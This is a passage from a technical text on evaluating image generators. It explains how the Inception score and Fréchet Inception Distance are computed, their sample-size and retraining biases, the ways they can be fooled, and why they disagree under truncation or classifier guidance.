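| Brock and colleagues | Training set | – | 233 | 377 | 348 |
| Brock and colleagues | Validation set | – | 166 | 234 | 241 |
| *Instance Selection for GANs* | Validation set | 59.1 | 148.2 | 225.9 | – |
| Yang and colleagues | Validation set | – | – | 232.2 | – |

Brock and colleagues explain that their training and validation scores differ because the Inception network learned from the training photographs. It therefore classifies those photographs with extra confidence, which raises the score. No similar explanation has been published for Barratt and Sharma's much lower value. They object that 5,000 images are too few to estimate the shares of 1,000 classes, but do not say how much this lowered their own figure.

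Whether a generator appears to match real images can depend on which real images it is compared with. In 2018, BigGAN scored 166.5 on 128-pixel images, well below the training photographs' 233 but about the same as the validation photographs' 166. An Inception score therefore means little without the scores of other generators and of real images, computed with the same network weights, image size, number of images and number of chunks.

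Even then, real photographs do not get the highest possible score. Their average entropy of 1.97 bits equals about 3.9 effective classes per image, so a set of them spread perfectly evenly across the classes could score at most about 255. Every generator in Yang and colleagues' main comparison scores higher than the validation photographs, at 257 to 319 against 232, although Barratt and Sharma suggested treating the photographs' score as, in some sense, an upper limit on what a generator could achieve.

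If the images are spread evenly over all 1,000 classes, a score of 319 means that the classifier's uncertainty about a typical generated image is equivalent to a choice among 3.1 equally likely classes. For the photographs, the figure is 4.3. The classifier's predictions are therefore more confident for generated images than for real ones, which often contain several objects or show one from an awkward angle.

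### The score in 2026

Researchers still report the Inception score, mostly alongside the Fréchet Inception Distance, which, unlike the Inception score, compares generated images with real ones. Yang and colleagues include both to allow comparison with earlier work. *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders* (2025) follows a widely shared protocol that also measures precision and recall, which assess realism and variety separately. Even so, not all published numbers are comparable. *ROMS-IMLE* (2026) notes that papers still differ, most notably in the Inception weights they use, and that these differences can shift the results.

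Current practice has also narrowed what the score measures. *RenGen* (2026), for example, evaluates 50 generated images for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. This fixed allocation means the classes are evenly represented as long as the generator draws recognisable objects. $H(y)$ is then close to its maximum for any competent generator, and differences in the score mostly reflect the classifier's confidence.

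The Inception score is still used outside ImageNet. *Towards Expressive and Faithful Audio-to-Image Generation* (2026) reports it for images generated from audio, but cautions that it may not fully capture the content of images unlike those in ImageNet. The paper also reports two scores designed to predict human preferences.

A rise in the Inception score is more persuasive when measures with different weaknesses also improve. In *Improved Distributional Diffusion Models* (2026), a new method for generating images in four steps raised the score from 40.3 to 162.5 and improved six other measures, including recall. This makes it unlikely that the generator simply traded variety for clearer pictures. An improvement in FID alone is weaker support because FID uses the same Inception network, and when Yang and colleagues trained on FID, the Inception score rose too.

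## The Fréchet Inception Distance: what it computes and what it misses

*GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues, 2017) introduced FID to compare generated images with real ones, which the Inception score does not do. The comparison uses Inception-v3's 2,048 features.

### From features to a distance

The calculation has four steps:

1. Run the real training images through Inception-v3 and record the 2,048 features of each.
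2. Compute the mean of every feature, which gives a list $m_r$, and the covariance matrix $C_r$. This is a 2,048 by 2,048 table with each feature's variance on the diagonal. The other entries record how strongly each pair of features varies together.
3. Do the same for 50,000 generated images to get $m_g$ and $C_g$.
4. Put the four results into the formula for the Fréchet distance:

$$\mathrm{FID}=\lVert m_g-m_r\rVert^2+\mathrm{Tr}\big(C_g+C_r-2(C_gC_r)^{1/2}\big).$$

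The first term is the sum of the squared differences between the two means of each feature. The second term compares how the features vary. $\mathrm{Tr}$ is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and the matrix square root measures how much the two patterns of variation overlap. If the features were uncorrelated, this term would be the sum of the squared differences between their standard deviations.

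The distance also depends on the correlations between features. If two features have the same means and a standard deviation of 1 in both sets, but their correlation is 0.9 in the real images and −0.9 in the generated ones, the distance is 2.26.

For two normal distributions, the formula gives the smallest average squared distance that points must travel to turn one distribution into the other. Heusel and colleagues reasoned that two distributions are the same if a rich enough set of functions has the same averages under both, and they chose polynomials of the Inception features as those functions. "For practical reasons" they used only the first two moments, the mean and covariance. They then assumed a normal distribution because it has the highest entropy for a given mean and covariance, and did not show that the features follow one.

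### Variety within a class

A generator with one fixed image per class and a generator with varied images both received an Inception score of 3.38. Their FIDs can differ, because the covariance matrix used in FID includes variation within classes as well as between them.

The distance may be small, though, even when a generator loses all variety within each class. Suppose a single feature averages −2 for cats and 2 for dogs, both equally common, with a standard deviation of 1 within each class. Its variance over all the images is $4+1=5$. A generator that produces only one fixed cat and one fixed dog, each at its class average, has a variance of 4, so the distance is $(\sqrt5-2)^2\approx 0.056$. It is this small because the overall standard deviation has fallen only from 2.24 to 2.

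Like the Inception score, FID gives an excellent result to a generator that copies its training images.

### The distortion tests

To show that FID behaves sensibly, Heusel and colleagues damaged photographs from CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, in six ways. They added random noise, blurred the pictures, covered parts with black rectangles, twisted them into swirls, turned random pixels black or white, or replaced some portraits with ImageNet photographs. Each kind of damage had four levels, starting from none. FID rose with each increase in damage in all six tests, while the Inception score fluctuated, stayed flat or even improved as the damage increased.

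The comparison was somewhat unfair to the Inception score, which suits ImageNet objects better than portraits. The tests checked only whether FID correctly orders different amounts of the same damage, so they provide little evidence about whether it can rank a generator with blurry faces against one with too few different faces. Nobody had optimised the damaged pictures for a low FID, either.

Heusel and colleagues also optimised for FID in the paper that introduced it. They used a falling FID to choose learning rates for image generators and to decide when to stop training.

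### One feature, several generators

With a single feature, the formula reduces to

$$\mathrm{FD}=(m_g-m_r)^2+(s_g-s_r)^2,$$

where $s$ is a standard deviation, because $s_g^2+s_r^2-2s_gs_r=(s_g-s_r)^2$. Let the real data follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

| What the generator produces | Mean | Standard deviation | Fréchet distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same distribution as the real data | 0 | 1 | 0 |
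| Always 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Real data shifted by 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Real data stretched to twice the width | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Only −1 and +1, equally often | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Three generators that fail in different ways all get a score of 1: one has no variety, one has the right variety in the wrong place, and one has too much. A fourth, which produces only two values, gets a perfect score.

The same ambiguity shows up in a real image generator. Chen (2026), in *What FID Hides*, varied the guidance of a diffusion model on six ImageNet classes. Guidance is a sampling method that pushes images towards a chosen class but reduces their variety. FID was lowest at a guidance strength of 2 and higher at both 1 and 8. At strength 1, recall averaged 0.75, but precision (the share of generated images that lie close to real ones) was only 0.4 to 0.65. At strength 8, precision reached up to 0.89, but recall fell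 as low as 0.025. Someone who saw only the FID would know that the generator had got worse, but not whether it needed more or less guidance.

### Matching the moments

The generator that outputs only −1 and +1 is an example of moment matching, in which two different distributions have the same mean and covariance. Chen proves that for every distribution whose features vary at all, there is a different distribution at an FID of exactly 0 from it. If the features are not normally distributed, a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance is one example. If they are, applying the −1 and +1 construction along each independent direction of variation gives one.

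Chen also built such a double for CIFAR-10, using all 2,048 features and 2,500 examples per set. Its FID was 0.003, compared with 19.5 for a second set of real photographs.

Those features did not come from actual images, but the method also works on pixels. Starting from random noise, Chen adjusted 512 images by gradient descent until their Inception features nearly matched the mean and covariance of a set of ImageNet photographs. The images still looked like noise, yet their FID was 24.7, while 512 held-out photographs got 58.6. The photographs scored so badly because 512 images are far too few for FID and because they, unlike the noise images, had not been fitted to the reference set. Even so, FID is clearly not measuring realism here, since the noise got the better score.

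Berthet, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *MIND*, started from 4,096 copies of one picture. They gave each copy a target in feature space, chosen so that the whole set would match the mean and covariance of real data, and altered its pixels to approach that target. FID fell to 11.2% of its original value, although the copies still looked like the same picture.

Both experiments were designed to find this weakness. An ordinary generator that drops a class or blurs its images will usually also change the mean or covariance, which FID detects. The risk that FID misses such failures grows when a model is trained or tuned to lower it.

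### How many images

Software has to resize each picture for Inception-v3 before computing the FID, so two laboratories that resize the same pictures differently can get different scores. *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (2021) reports that these differences can be vast.

FID also depends on the number of images. A covariance matrix for 2,048 features needs more than 2,048 images, or it will show no variation in some directions. Even with enough images, a perfect generator gets an FID above 0, because its sample mean and covariance differ from the true values by chance, and any difference makes the distance positive.

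The one-feature example shows how this bias depends on the generator. Suppose the generator produces normally distributed values with the right mean and a standard deviation of $c$, and one scores $N$ of them against the exact real mean and deviation. The expected distance is about

$$(1-c)^2+\frac{c^2+c/2}{N}.$$

The fraction is the bias, which is $1.5/N$ for a perfect generator and 0 for one that always outputs 0, so it favours generators with too little variety. Chen observed this with real features, where shrinking the variation in a set of 2,500 by a tenth improved its FID slightly, from 19.50 to 19.43.

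With many features, most of the bias comes from errors in estimating the covariance matrix, which is why FID needs so many images. For 2,048 independent, normally distributed features of equal variance, errors in the covariances add about 500 times as much to the expected distance as errors in the means.

Chong and Forsyth showed that for any generator the bias in FID is roughly $K/N$, where $N$ is the number of samples and $K$ depends on the generator. They measured FID at many sample sizes for four GAN designs and found very different values of $K$. Even two separately trained GANs with the same architecture switched order in the FID ranking as $N$ changed.

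For example, suppose generator A has a true FID of 10.0 and $K=50{,}000$, and generator B has a true FID of 10.5 and $K=10{,}000$. With 50,000 images, A scores 11.0 and B scores 10.7, so B appears better even though its true FID is worse. A scores better only with more than 80,000 images.

Bińkowski, Sutherland and colleagues (2018) showed in *Demystifying MMD GANs* that no unbiased estimator of FID exists. Chong and Forsyth removed most of the bias with the same extrapolation they used for the Inception score, here based on 15 sample sizes from 5,000 to 50,000 images. As a check, they predicted the FID for 100,000 images from 50,000, and the predictions were very accurate.

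They advise against ever comparing generators at a fixed number of images. That seems too strict when the gap in FID is large, since a difference in bias can reverse a ranking only if it exceeds the true difference. The advice is sound for gaps of a few tenths of a point.

### Retraining the same model

Extrapolation corrects the score of one trained network, but training the same design again gives a different FID. In *The FID Lottery*, Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026) measured this effect by training several hundred networks, which took about 100,000 hours on H100 processors. All were SiT models, which turn noise into images as diffusion models do, and all were trained on ImageNet at 256 by 256 pixels.

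In the central experiment, they trained one design 25 times with different random seeds, the numbers that determine a program's random choices. They then drew ten sets of 50,000 images from each network, without guidance. The 250 FIDs ranged from 33.59 to 35.69, with a mean of 34.74. The standard deviation of a single network's ten scores averaged 0.137. The 25 network averages had a standard deviation of 0.438, so FID varied 3.2 times as much between networks as between sets of images from the same network.

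When researchers report an error bar, they usually compute it by resampling images from a single network. This leaves out the larger variation between networks, however many images they draw.

Dufour and colleagues also varied one source of randomness at a time:

| What differed between training runs | Standard deviation of the network averages |
|---|---|
| Everything | 0.438 |
| Random noise added during training | 0.336 |
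| Starting weights | 0.294 |
| Order of the training images | 0.221 |
| Nothing but rounding in the hardware | 0.047 |

The training noise matters slightly more than the starting weights, which many people have in mind when they blame a random seed. Rounding differences typically changed the final weights by 5 to 6% but hardly affected FID.

Larger models and longer training did not remove the spread in FID between runs. Across four model sizes and checkpoints up to two million training steps, the standard deviation between runs was 0.74% to 2.06% of the mean FID, with a median of 1.30%. For the largest model, the best run needed one million steps to reach the FID that the worst run reached after two million. A researcher who trained a new method only once could easily report that it doubled training speed when the difference came from a good seed.

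Tuning the guidance strength separately for every network and sampling seed reduced the spread to 0.67%, with a mean FID of 7.42. It also changed which networks looked best. The rank correlation between the guided and unguided orderings was 0.73, and 8 of the 25 networks moved by at least five places.

### How large a gap has to be

These figures make it possible to work out when two metrics really disagree. Suppose two methods have the same true FID of $F$, the standard deviation between training runs is a fraction $v$ of $F$, and a laboratory trains each method $n$ times. The difference between their average scores then has a standard deviation of $vF\sqrt{2/n}$. In 95% of cases, chance alone produces a gap no larger than

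$$1.96\,vF\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{n}}\approx 2.77\,\frac{vF}{\sqrt n}.$$

With the median spread of 1.30%, the thresholds are as follows.

| Training runs per method | Gap needed, as a share of FID | Gap needed at an FID of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6% | 0.54 |
| 5 | 1.6% | 0.24 |
| 25 | 0.7% | 0.11 |

These values assume that the laboratory averages out the noise from resampling. With one set of images per network, the 3.6% becomes about 3.8%.

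Dufour and colleagues call gaps below 1.3% inconclusive in their summary, but use 2% in their advice to practitioners. Elsewhere they say that a gain below about 3 to 4% needs confirmation from several training runs. The 1.3% and 2% thresholds are useful for dismissing small gaps, but a gap above them may still be noise, because by the formula above, two single runs of the same method differ by more than 1.3% almost half the time and by more than 2% over a quarter of the time.

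A second metric needs its own threshold. Dufour and colleagues computed the Fréchet distance for the same 25 networks using DINOv2, a feature network trained without labels, and found a spread of 0.86%, which gives a threshold of 2.4% for single runs. FID and the DINOv2 distance therefore disagree about two methods if one method is better on FID by more than 3.6% and the other is better on the DINOv2 distance by more than 2.4%. If FID improves by 5% and the DINOv2 distance worsens by 1%, only the FID change exceeds its threshold, which is a reason for suspicion but not yet a contradiction.

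Luck affects the two metrics together, though the rule treats its effects as unrelated. The two distances ranked the 25 networks by average score almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.99. A lucky training run looks good on both, so a small gain on both metrics from one run may still be luck, and checking that takes a second run. But luck will seldom push the two metrics in opposite directions, so a clear disagreement is stronger evidence than the separate thresholds suggest.

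The right threshold also depends on what is being compared. A comparison of methods has to allow for the spread from retraining, but a test of whether further training on a score made one particular network better or worse has to allow only for the spread from resampling images. The resampling spread was about 0.4%, so the threshold is roughly 1.1% with a single set of images per network.

All these percentages come from one family of models, with mean FIDs between about 7 and 71. Many recent generators score near 1.5, and nobody has shown that the same percentages hold at FIDs that low.

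### Kernel distances

Two newer metrics avoid both the normal distribution and the sample bias. They rely on a kernel, a function $k$ that gives the similarity of two lists of features. The squared maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, compares average similarities:

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\mathbb{E}\,k(x,x')+\mathbb{E}\,k(y,y')-2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(x,y),$$

where $x$ and $x'$ are generated images and $y$ and $y'$ are real ones. If the two sets have the same distribution, images are as similar across the sets as within them, and the result is 0. Leaving out the similarity of each image to itself gives an estimate that is correct on average at any sample size.

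The Kernel Inception Distance (KID), which Bińkowski and colleagues proposed, applies this to Inception features with a cubic polynomial as the kernel. A cubic kernel detects differences only in the first three moments, so KID, like FID, misses differences in higher moments. It gives a score of 0 to the generator that outputs only −1 and +1, because that generator and the normal distribution are both symmetric and so have third moments of 0. Chen's noise images also had a KID as close to 0 as that of held-out photographs. Chong and Forsyth add that KID has a relatively high variance, which they think explains why few researchers had adopted it.

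CMMD changes both the kernel and the network. It uses a Gaussian kernel, which in principle detects any difference between two distributions. In the one-feature example, with a kernel of width 1, the squared MMD for the generator that outputs −1 and +1 is 0.044. The features come from CLIP, a network trained on 400 million captioned images, according to *Tortoise and Hare Guidance* (2025). *M3-Score* reports that CMMD's developers found cases where FID contradicted human judges or improved as images became more distorted, while CMMD behaved consistently.

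A Gaussian kernel still gives a single number, which doesn't show how a generator fails. The generator that always outputs 0 gets 0.16 and the one shifted by 1 gets 0.18, so their opposite failures remain hard to tell apart. The user also has to choose the kernel's width, and a very wide kernel detects little except a difference in means.

A metric that can in principle detect every difference between distributions can still be vulnerable to optimisation. In the experiment with 4,096 copies of one picture, Berthet and colleagues also computed a Gaussian-kernel MMD on Inception features. It fell to 12.2% of its original value, almost as far as FID, although the alterations had targeted only the mean and covariance. Their own metric, MIND, projects the features onto many random directions, sorts the values along each and compares the sorted lists. It was more robust, but still fell to 31.1%.

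KID and the standard version of MIND use the same Inception-v3 features as FID, so all three miss any flaw those features don't capture. Bińkowski and colleagues warned in 2018 that "fixed representations can easily be tricked", yet in the same paper they used KID to adjust learning rates during training. CMMD is a better candidate for a held-out measure because it uses different features. Dufour and colleagues did not measure how much KID or CMMD varies when a model is retrained, so neither has a comparable threshold for deciding when it disagrees with FID.

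## When the Inception score and FID disagree

When a poor generator starts to produce recognisable, varied objects, its Inception score and FID usually both improve. The two scores disagree when the generated images become easier to classify than real ones.

### An example with two classes

Barratt and Sharma's example of two overlapping classes can show where this happens. Each class is normally distributed with a variance of 2, one centred on −1 and the other on 1. For a value $x$, the best possible classifier gives the class centred on 1 a probability of $1/(1+e^{-x})$. The combined real data have a mean of 0 and a variance of 3 (2 within the classes and 1 between them), so their standard deviation is about 1.73.

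Suppose a generator outputs only $-a$ and $+a$, equally often. Its outputs have the same mean as the real data and a standard deviation of $a$. The real data's standard deviation is 1.73, so the Fréchet distance between the two is $(a-1.73)^2$. An Inception-type score, computed with the best classifier, can reach at most 2.

| Output | Inception-type score | Fréchet distance |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 1.00 | 3.0 |
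| −1 or +1 | 1.12 | 0.5 |
| −1.73 or +1.73 | 1.31 | 0 |
| −3 or +3 | 1.65 | 1.6 |
| −10 or +10 | 1.999 | 68 |
| The real data | 1.22 | 0 |

Increasing $a$ improves both scores until it reaches 1.73. Beyond that, the Inception-type score keeps rising, but the Fréchet distance grows too, slowly at first and then very fast. Someone who tuned $a$ on the Inception-type score alone would keep increasing it indefinitely, but if they also checked the Fréchet distance, they would stop at 1.73. Even at 1.73, the generator produces only two values, and neither score reveals this fault.

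### Images from a robust classifier

The same disagreement appeared with real images in 2019, when Santurkar and colleagues generated pictures without training a generator. They used a single image classifier, a standard design called ResNet-50, which they had made adversarially robust. Ordinary training minimises a classifier's average error $L$ on labelled images. Adversarial training minimises the error after the most damaging small change $\delta$ to each image:

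$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon}L_\theta(x+\delta,\,y)\Big],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the classifier's weights. In practice, each training step runs a short attack on the images and then adjusts the weights so that the classifier labels the attacked images correctly. For ImageNet the attack took seven gradient steps and could move an image by a distance of at most 3, measured as the square root of the summed squared changes to its colour values.

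To make a picture of a chosen class, the researchers did the following:

1. They fitted a multivariate normal distribution to the pixels of the real images in that class, at a quarter of the full width and height.
2. They drew a random starting image from this distribution and enlarged it to 224 by 224 pixels. It had the average colours of the class and the usual correlations between pixels, but no further structure.
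3. They took 60 gradient steps that raised the classifier's score for the class, keeping the image within a distance of 40 from its starting point.

The last limit is 13 times as large as the changes the classifier had learned to resist.

The resulting images had an Inception score of 259.0 and an FID of 36.0, against 233.1 and 7.4 for BigGAN, the leading generator of the time. Santurkar and colleagues explain the high Inception score by calling their samples "essentially adversarial examples", which often transfer from one network to another. An image optimised for a confident classification by their classifier therefore tends to get one from Inception-v3 too, and the Inception score measures that confidence. A GAN is instead trained to make images that a discriminator can't distinguish from real ones, which should help its FID.

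Santurkar and colleagues did not test this explanation, and the two BigGAN figures in the comparison seem to come from different models. Brock and colleagues list the Inception score of 233.1 with an FID of 9.3, for 256-pixel images. The FID of 7.4 matches a deeper version at 128 pixels, whose Inception score was 166.5. The fair FID comparison is therefore probably 36.0 for the robust classifier against 9.3 for BigGAN, so the classifier still does much worse.

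The robust classifier's lead on the Inception score is less secure. Santurkar and colleagues note that their images were 224 pixels wide and BigGAN's 256, and image size strongly affects the score of real photographs. Brock and colleagues also chose the setting that produced the 233.1 to match the score of real validation photographs rather than to get the highest score possible. When they aimed for the highest score, the same model reached 291 with an FID of 25, which beats the robust classifier on both measures.

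### What the classifier had learned

Santurkar and colleagues' images had an FID of 36, but the random samples they show have recognisable features of the intended classes, although their classifier was only 45% accurate on ImageNet. The altered noise with which Barratt and Sharma fooled the Inception score had no such content.

Adversarial training probably accounts for the difference. An ordinary classifier can rely on faint patterns that people don't notice, so adding them is the quickest way to raise a class score. If small changes can no longer alter the prediction, raising the score takes a larger change, which is more likely to add something people can see, such as stripes or fur.

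The researchers used the same method to turn sketches into pictures, fill in missing regions and sharpen small images. They could score the sharpened images without a classifier, by comparing each one with the original photograph pixel by pixel. On a nine-class version of ImageNet, their method scored 21.53 decibels, against 21.30 for a standard enlargement formula (higher is better). The gain is small but larger than the statistical uncertainty, and transfer between networks cannot explain it.

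A robust classifier can still learn the wrong property. The researchers trained one to tell horses from zebras under a different limit on the attacks, which capped the change to each pixel separately. It seemed to associate horses with blue sky, which is common in horse photographs. Adding blue sky to a picture of a zebra doesn't make it a horse, and following the classifier's gradients did not produce plausible horses.

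The results on CIFAR-10 are harder to interpret. The robust classifier's images scored only 7.5, below BigGAN (9.22), an older Wasserstein GAN (8.4) and real photographs (11.2). This fits the transfer explanation, because a classifier trained on CIFAR-10's ten classes shares neither classes nor training images with Inception-v3. But the score could also be low because the classifier learned fewer useful features from ten classes than it would have from a thousand, and Santurkar and colleagues expect their method to work better on richer datasets. The images may well contain both real class features and patterns that excite the network, but the two scores are not enough to determine the proportions.

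The high FID isn't conclusive either. The starting images were crude, and the gradient steps added features of the class but weren't optimised to match the full range of real photographs. Santurkar and colleagues suggest a richer distribution of starting images, such as several normal distributions per class.

### Applying the same gradients to good images

If crude starting images caused much of the high FID, the gradients of a robust classifier should do better on images that are already good. In *BIGRoC*, Ganz and Elad applied such gradients to the finished output of existing generators, adjusting each image in a few steps (seven on CIFAR-10) so that a robust classifier recognised its class more confidently. They kept the changes small, typically limiting them to an average of about 5% of a pixel's range for the weaker CIFAR-10 generators.

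Both scores improved for every generator in their main tests. The table shows the results when the method knew the intended class.

| Generator | FID before | FID after | Inception score before | Inception score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple conditional GAN, CIFAR-10 | 29.26 | 8.89 | 6.95 | 8.57 |
| BigGAN, CIFAR-10 | 7.45 | 6.79 | 9.38 | 9.47 |
| BigGAN-deep, ImageNet, 128 pixels | 6.02 | 5.71 | 145.8 | 226.2 |
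| Guided diffusion, ImageNet, 128 pixels | 2.97 | 2.53 | 141.4 | 169.7 |
| Guided diffusion, ImageNet, 256 pixels | 3.94 | 3.63 | 215.8 | 260.0 |

Ganz and Elad tested whether the method succeeded merely by making images easier to classify. They repeated the procedure on a Wasserstein GAN, using Inception-v3, the scoring network, as the guide. This should have worked best if the gains came from the guide's similarity to the scoring network. But FID fell only from 22.62 to 21.78, compared with 16.28 for the robust classifier, and the changes had no visible meaning.

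A second experiment varied the strength of the adversarial training. Without correction, the FID was 22.32. A classifier with no adversarial training lowered it to 19.71, and classifiers trained against attacks of size 0.25, 0.5 and 1 lowered it to 18.79, 16.19 and 15.87. Since all these classifiers learned from the same dataset, the steady improvement suggests that most of the gain comes from robustness.

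This is fairly good evidence that the gradients add something real, but it has gaps. Inception-v3 was trained on ImageNet's classes rather than CIFAR-10's, so it may have been a poor guide for reasons unrelated to robustness. Ganz and Elad argue that FID is more detached from classification than the Inception score, which is true of its formula, but both scores use the same network. They judged the visual improvement themselves, without independent viewers, and they set the permitted change separately for each CIFAR-10 generator. If they used FID to choose those limits, it was no longer a held-out measure.

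More recent work uses robust gradients during image generation. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) adversarially trains the classifier that guides its generator, following a 2023 proposal. It cites an earlier finding that one can arbitrarily alter an ordinary classifier's gradients without changing its accuracy, so even an accurate classifier's gradients may not point towards anything a person would recognise. Adversarial training constrains the gradients because the attack used in training depends on them.

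### Truncation and guidance

Most leading generators have a setting that makes the scores disagree, and turning it up traces nearly the same curve as raising $a$ in the two-class example. For BigGAN the setting is truncation, which narrows the range of its random input numbers.

Diffusion models had no equivalent until Dhariwal and Nichol (2021), in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, introduced classifier guidance. They trained a classifier on images with various amounts of added noise. At each denoising step, the classifier's gradient shows which change to the half-finished image would make the chosen class more probable, and the sampler moves the image a little that way. With a guidance scale of $s$, the images come approximately from a distribution proportional to

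$$p(x\mid y)\;p(y\mid x)^{s},$$

where $p(x\mid y)$ is the diffusion model's own distribution for class $y$ and $p(y\mid x)$ is the classifier's probability for that class.

Variety falls because of the exponent $s$. When $s=1$, an image to which the classifier gives a probability of 0.5 keeps half its weight relative to one with a probability of 1. When $s=10$, it keeps about a thousandth. Real photographs that show an animal half hidden or from behind are often this ambiguous, and strong guidance removes nearly all of them. The factor $p(x\mid y)$ limits the damage, since an image to which the diffusion model gives a very low probability remains improbable. Barratt and Sharma's attack on the Inception score had no such constraint.

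| Generator (256 pixels) | Setting | FID | Inception score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigGAN | No truncation | 8.7 | 142 |
| BigGAN | Truncation with the best FID | 7.7 | 178 |
| BigGAN | Truncation that matches the score of real photographs | 9.3 | 233 |
| BigGAN | Truncation with the highest Inception score | 25 | 291 |
| Diffusion model | No guidance | 10.9 | 101 |
| Diffusion model | Guidance scale 1 | 4.6 | 187 |
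| Diffusion model | Guidance scale 10 | 9.1 | 284 |

In both cases, a little pressure improves both scores, and more pressure raises the Inception score but worsens FID. For the diffusion model, precision rose from 0.69 to 0.82 and then 0.88, while recall fell from 0.63 to 0.52 and then 0.32. The gain in realism (precision) outweighed the loss of variety (recall) in the first step but not in the second.

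The diffusion model in this table took the class as an input. Dhariwal and Nichol also guided a model that did not, and a guidance scale of 1 made both scores worse. FID rose from 26.2 to 33.0, and the Inception score fell from 39.7 to 32.9. The classifier gave the images a probability of about 50% for the intended class, but they did not look like that class. At a scale of 10, the probabilities rose to nearly 100%, the images looked right, and both scores were much better than without guidance.

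### Does guidance attack the classifier?

Classifier guidance follows a classifier's gradient, which resembles the way adversarial examples are made. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, asked whether it improves FID and the Inception score simply because it is adversarial against image classifiers such as the one used to compute both scores. If so, the record results of guided diffusion models would be weak evidence of the quality of their images.

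Their answer was to remove the classifier. They trained one diffusion network that sometimes receives the class label and sometimes, in 10 or 20% of cases for the best results, a blank. At each sampling step the network predicts the noise in the current image $z$ twice, once with the class label $c$ and once without, and the sampler combines the predictions:

$$\tilde\epsilon=(1+w)\,\epsilon(z,c)-w\,\epsilon(z).$$

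The difference between the predictions reflects what the label contributes, and $w$ sets how strongly the formula exaggerates it. With $w=0$, the formula returns the ordinary prediction for the class.

Ho and Salimans tested values of $w$ from 0 to 4 in steps of 0.1. For ImageNet at 128 pixels and 256 sampling steps, the results include the following:

| Guidance strength $w$ | FID | Inception score |
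|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.27 | 82 |
| 0.3 | 2.43 | 158 |
| 0.5 | 2.98 | 208 |
| 1 | 7.86 | 298 |
| 2 | 15.93 | 377 |
| 4 | 21.53 | 421 |

The curve has the same shape as before, and the lowest FID is below the 2.97 that Dhariwal and Nichol reached at this size with a classifier. The new method runs the network twice per step, and when the number of steps was halved to make the computing time comparable, its best FID was 3.02. The procedure uses no classifier gradient. Ho and Salimans add that the combined prediction is not, in general, the gradient of any classifier, because nothing constrains the network's outputs to form one. They conclude that a generator can do well on both scores without a gradient attack on an image classifier.

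That answers the question as they put it, but leaves three others open. The result proves only that an attack is not necessary, so classifier guidance may still sometimes involve one. Dhariwal and Nichol report that they could raise the guidance scale tenfold without getting adversarial examples. But with their unconditional model at a scale of 1, the classifier assigned a probability of about 50% to the intended classes for images that did not look like those classes to a person.

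How the classifier was trained matters here. In *Diffusion Classifier Guidance for Non-robust Classifiers*, Vaeth, Kumar and colleagues (2025) compared a classifier trained on clean portraits with one trained on noisy portraits. The first classifier's accuracy fell to chance within the first quarter of the noising steps, and its gradients changed abruptly from one step to the next. The second gave much steadier gradients, which tend to introduce features gradually. Dhariwal and Nichol also trained their classifier on noisy images. This makes an attack less likely but doesn't rule it out, because resistance to random noise is a weaker property than resistance to deliberate attacks.

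The formula for classifier-free guidance comes from an implicit classifier, which compares how probable an image is with and without the label, so sampling still favours images that clearly belong to one class. Zhao and Schwing (2025), in *Studying Classifier(-Free) Guidance From a Classifier-Centric Perspective*, found that classifier guidance and classifier-free guidance both work by pushing half-finished images away from decision boundaries, where classes are hard to tell apart. A generator can therefore raise its Inception score by exaggerating its classes, even if it isn't tricking any network. At $w=3$, Ho and Salimans's samples have visibly saturated colours.

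The third difficulty is the choice of $w$. Ho and Salimans were studying the trade-off, so they published results across the range. A team that tries many values of $w$ and reports the one with the lowest FID has selected on FID, and can no longer use it as a held-out measure for that generator. With only one setting to tune and a smooth curve, this selection probably makes the reported FID only slightly too low. But the value of $w$ that scores best with Inception-v3 may not be the one people would choose.

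### Scoring above real photographs

An Inception score above that of real photographs is a warning sign. In Yang and colleagues' comparison, for example, generated images scored about 300, while real photographs scored 232.2. Guidance alone can raise the score above that of real photographs. In the 128-pixel results above, the score passes the validation photographs' 166 between $w=0.3$ and $w=0.4$, just after FID reaches its minimum.

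FID is not always lowest where generated images are about as easy to classify as real ones, although that would make sense. BigGAN's best FID at 256 pixels came with an Inception score of 178, far below the 233 of real photographs.

A generator can get a high Inception score without losing variety. Yang and colleagues report a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 0.66 for the validation photographs. One generator with an Inception score of 304.6 had a precision of 0.82 and a recall of 0.59, which is what strong guidance would produce. Another, which they trained directly on Fréchet distances, had an Inception score of 310.1, a precision of 0.77 and a recall of 0.68. Its images were easier to classify than the photographs but, as measured by recall, covered the range of real images at least as well.

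### Four patterns

The table lists what a change in the two scores most often suggests, provided that both changes are larger than chance would produce.

| Inception score | FID | Likely reading | Example | Useful check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better | Better | Clearer images without a serious loss of variety | Weak guidance; the corrections of Ganz and Elad | Whether anyone tuned on either score, since both use Inception-v3 |
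| Better | Worse | Exaggerated classes, lost variety or adversarial patterns | The robust classifier's images compared with BigGAN's; strong guidance | Recall, a look at many images from one class, and a different feature network |
| Worse | Better | More varied images, or ones that are less exaggerated | Reducing $w$ from 4 to 0.3 | Whether the Inception score is still near that of real photographs |
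| Worse | Worse | A real decline, often from a fault in training or sampling | Guidance at scale 1 for the model without class inputs | The images themselves, and the settings last changed |

The second row has an exception. Yang and colleagues took a generator with an FID of 3.31 and trained it to match real images in the features of SigLIP, a network that learned from images and text. They found that its objects had better structure after the training. Its Fréchet distance in the features of CLIP, which had played no part in the training, fell from 23.3 to 10.8 times that of real validation photographs. But its Inception score rose from 254.6 to 399.4 and its FID worsened to 7.71, which looks like severe exaggeration. Those two scores alone would not distinguish this improved generator from one sampled with too much guidance.

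## Why the Inception score and FID can both be wrong

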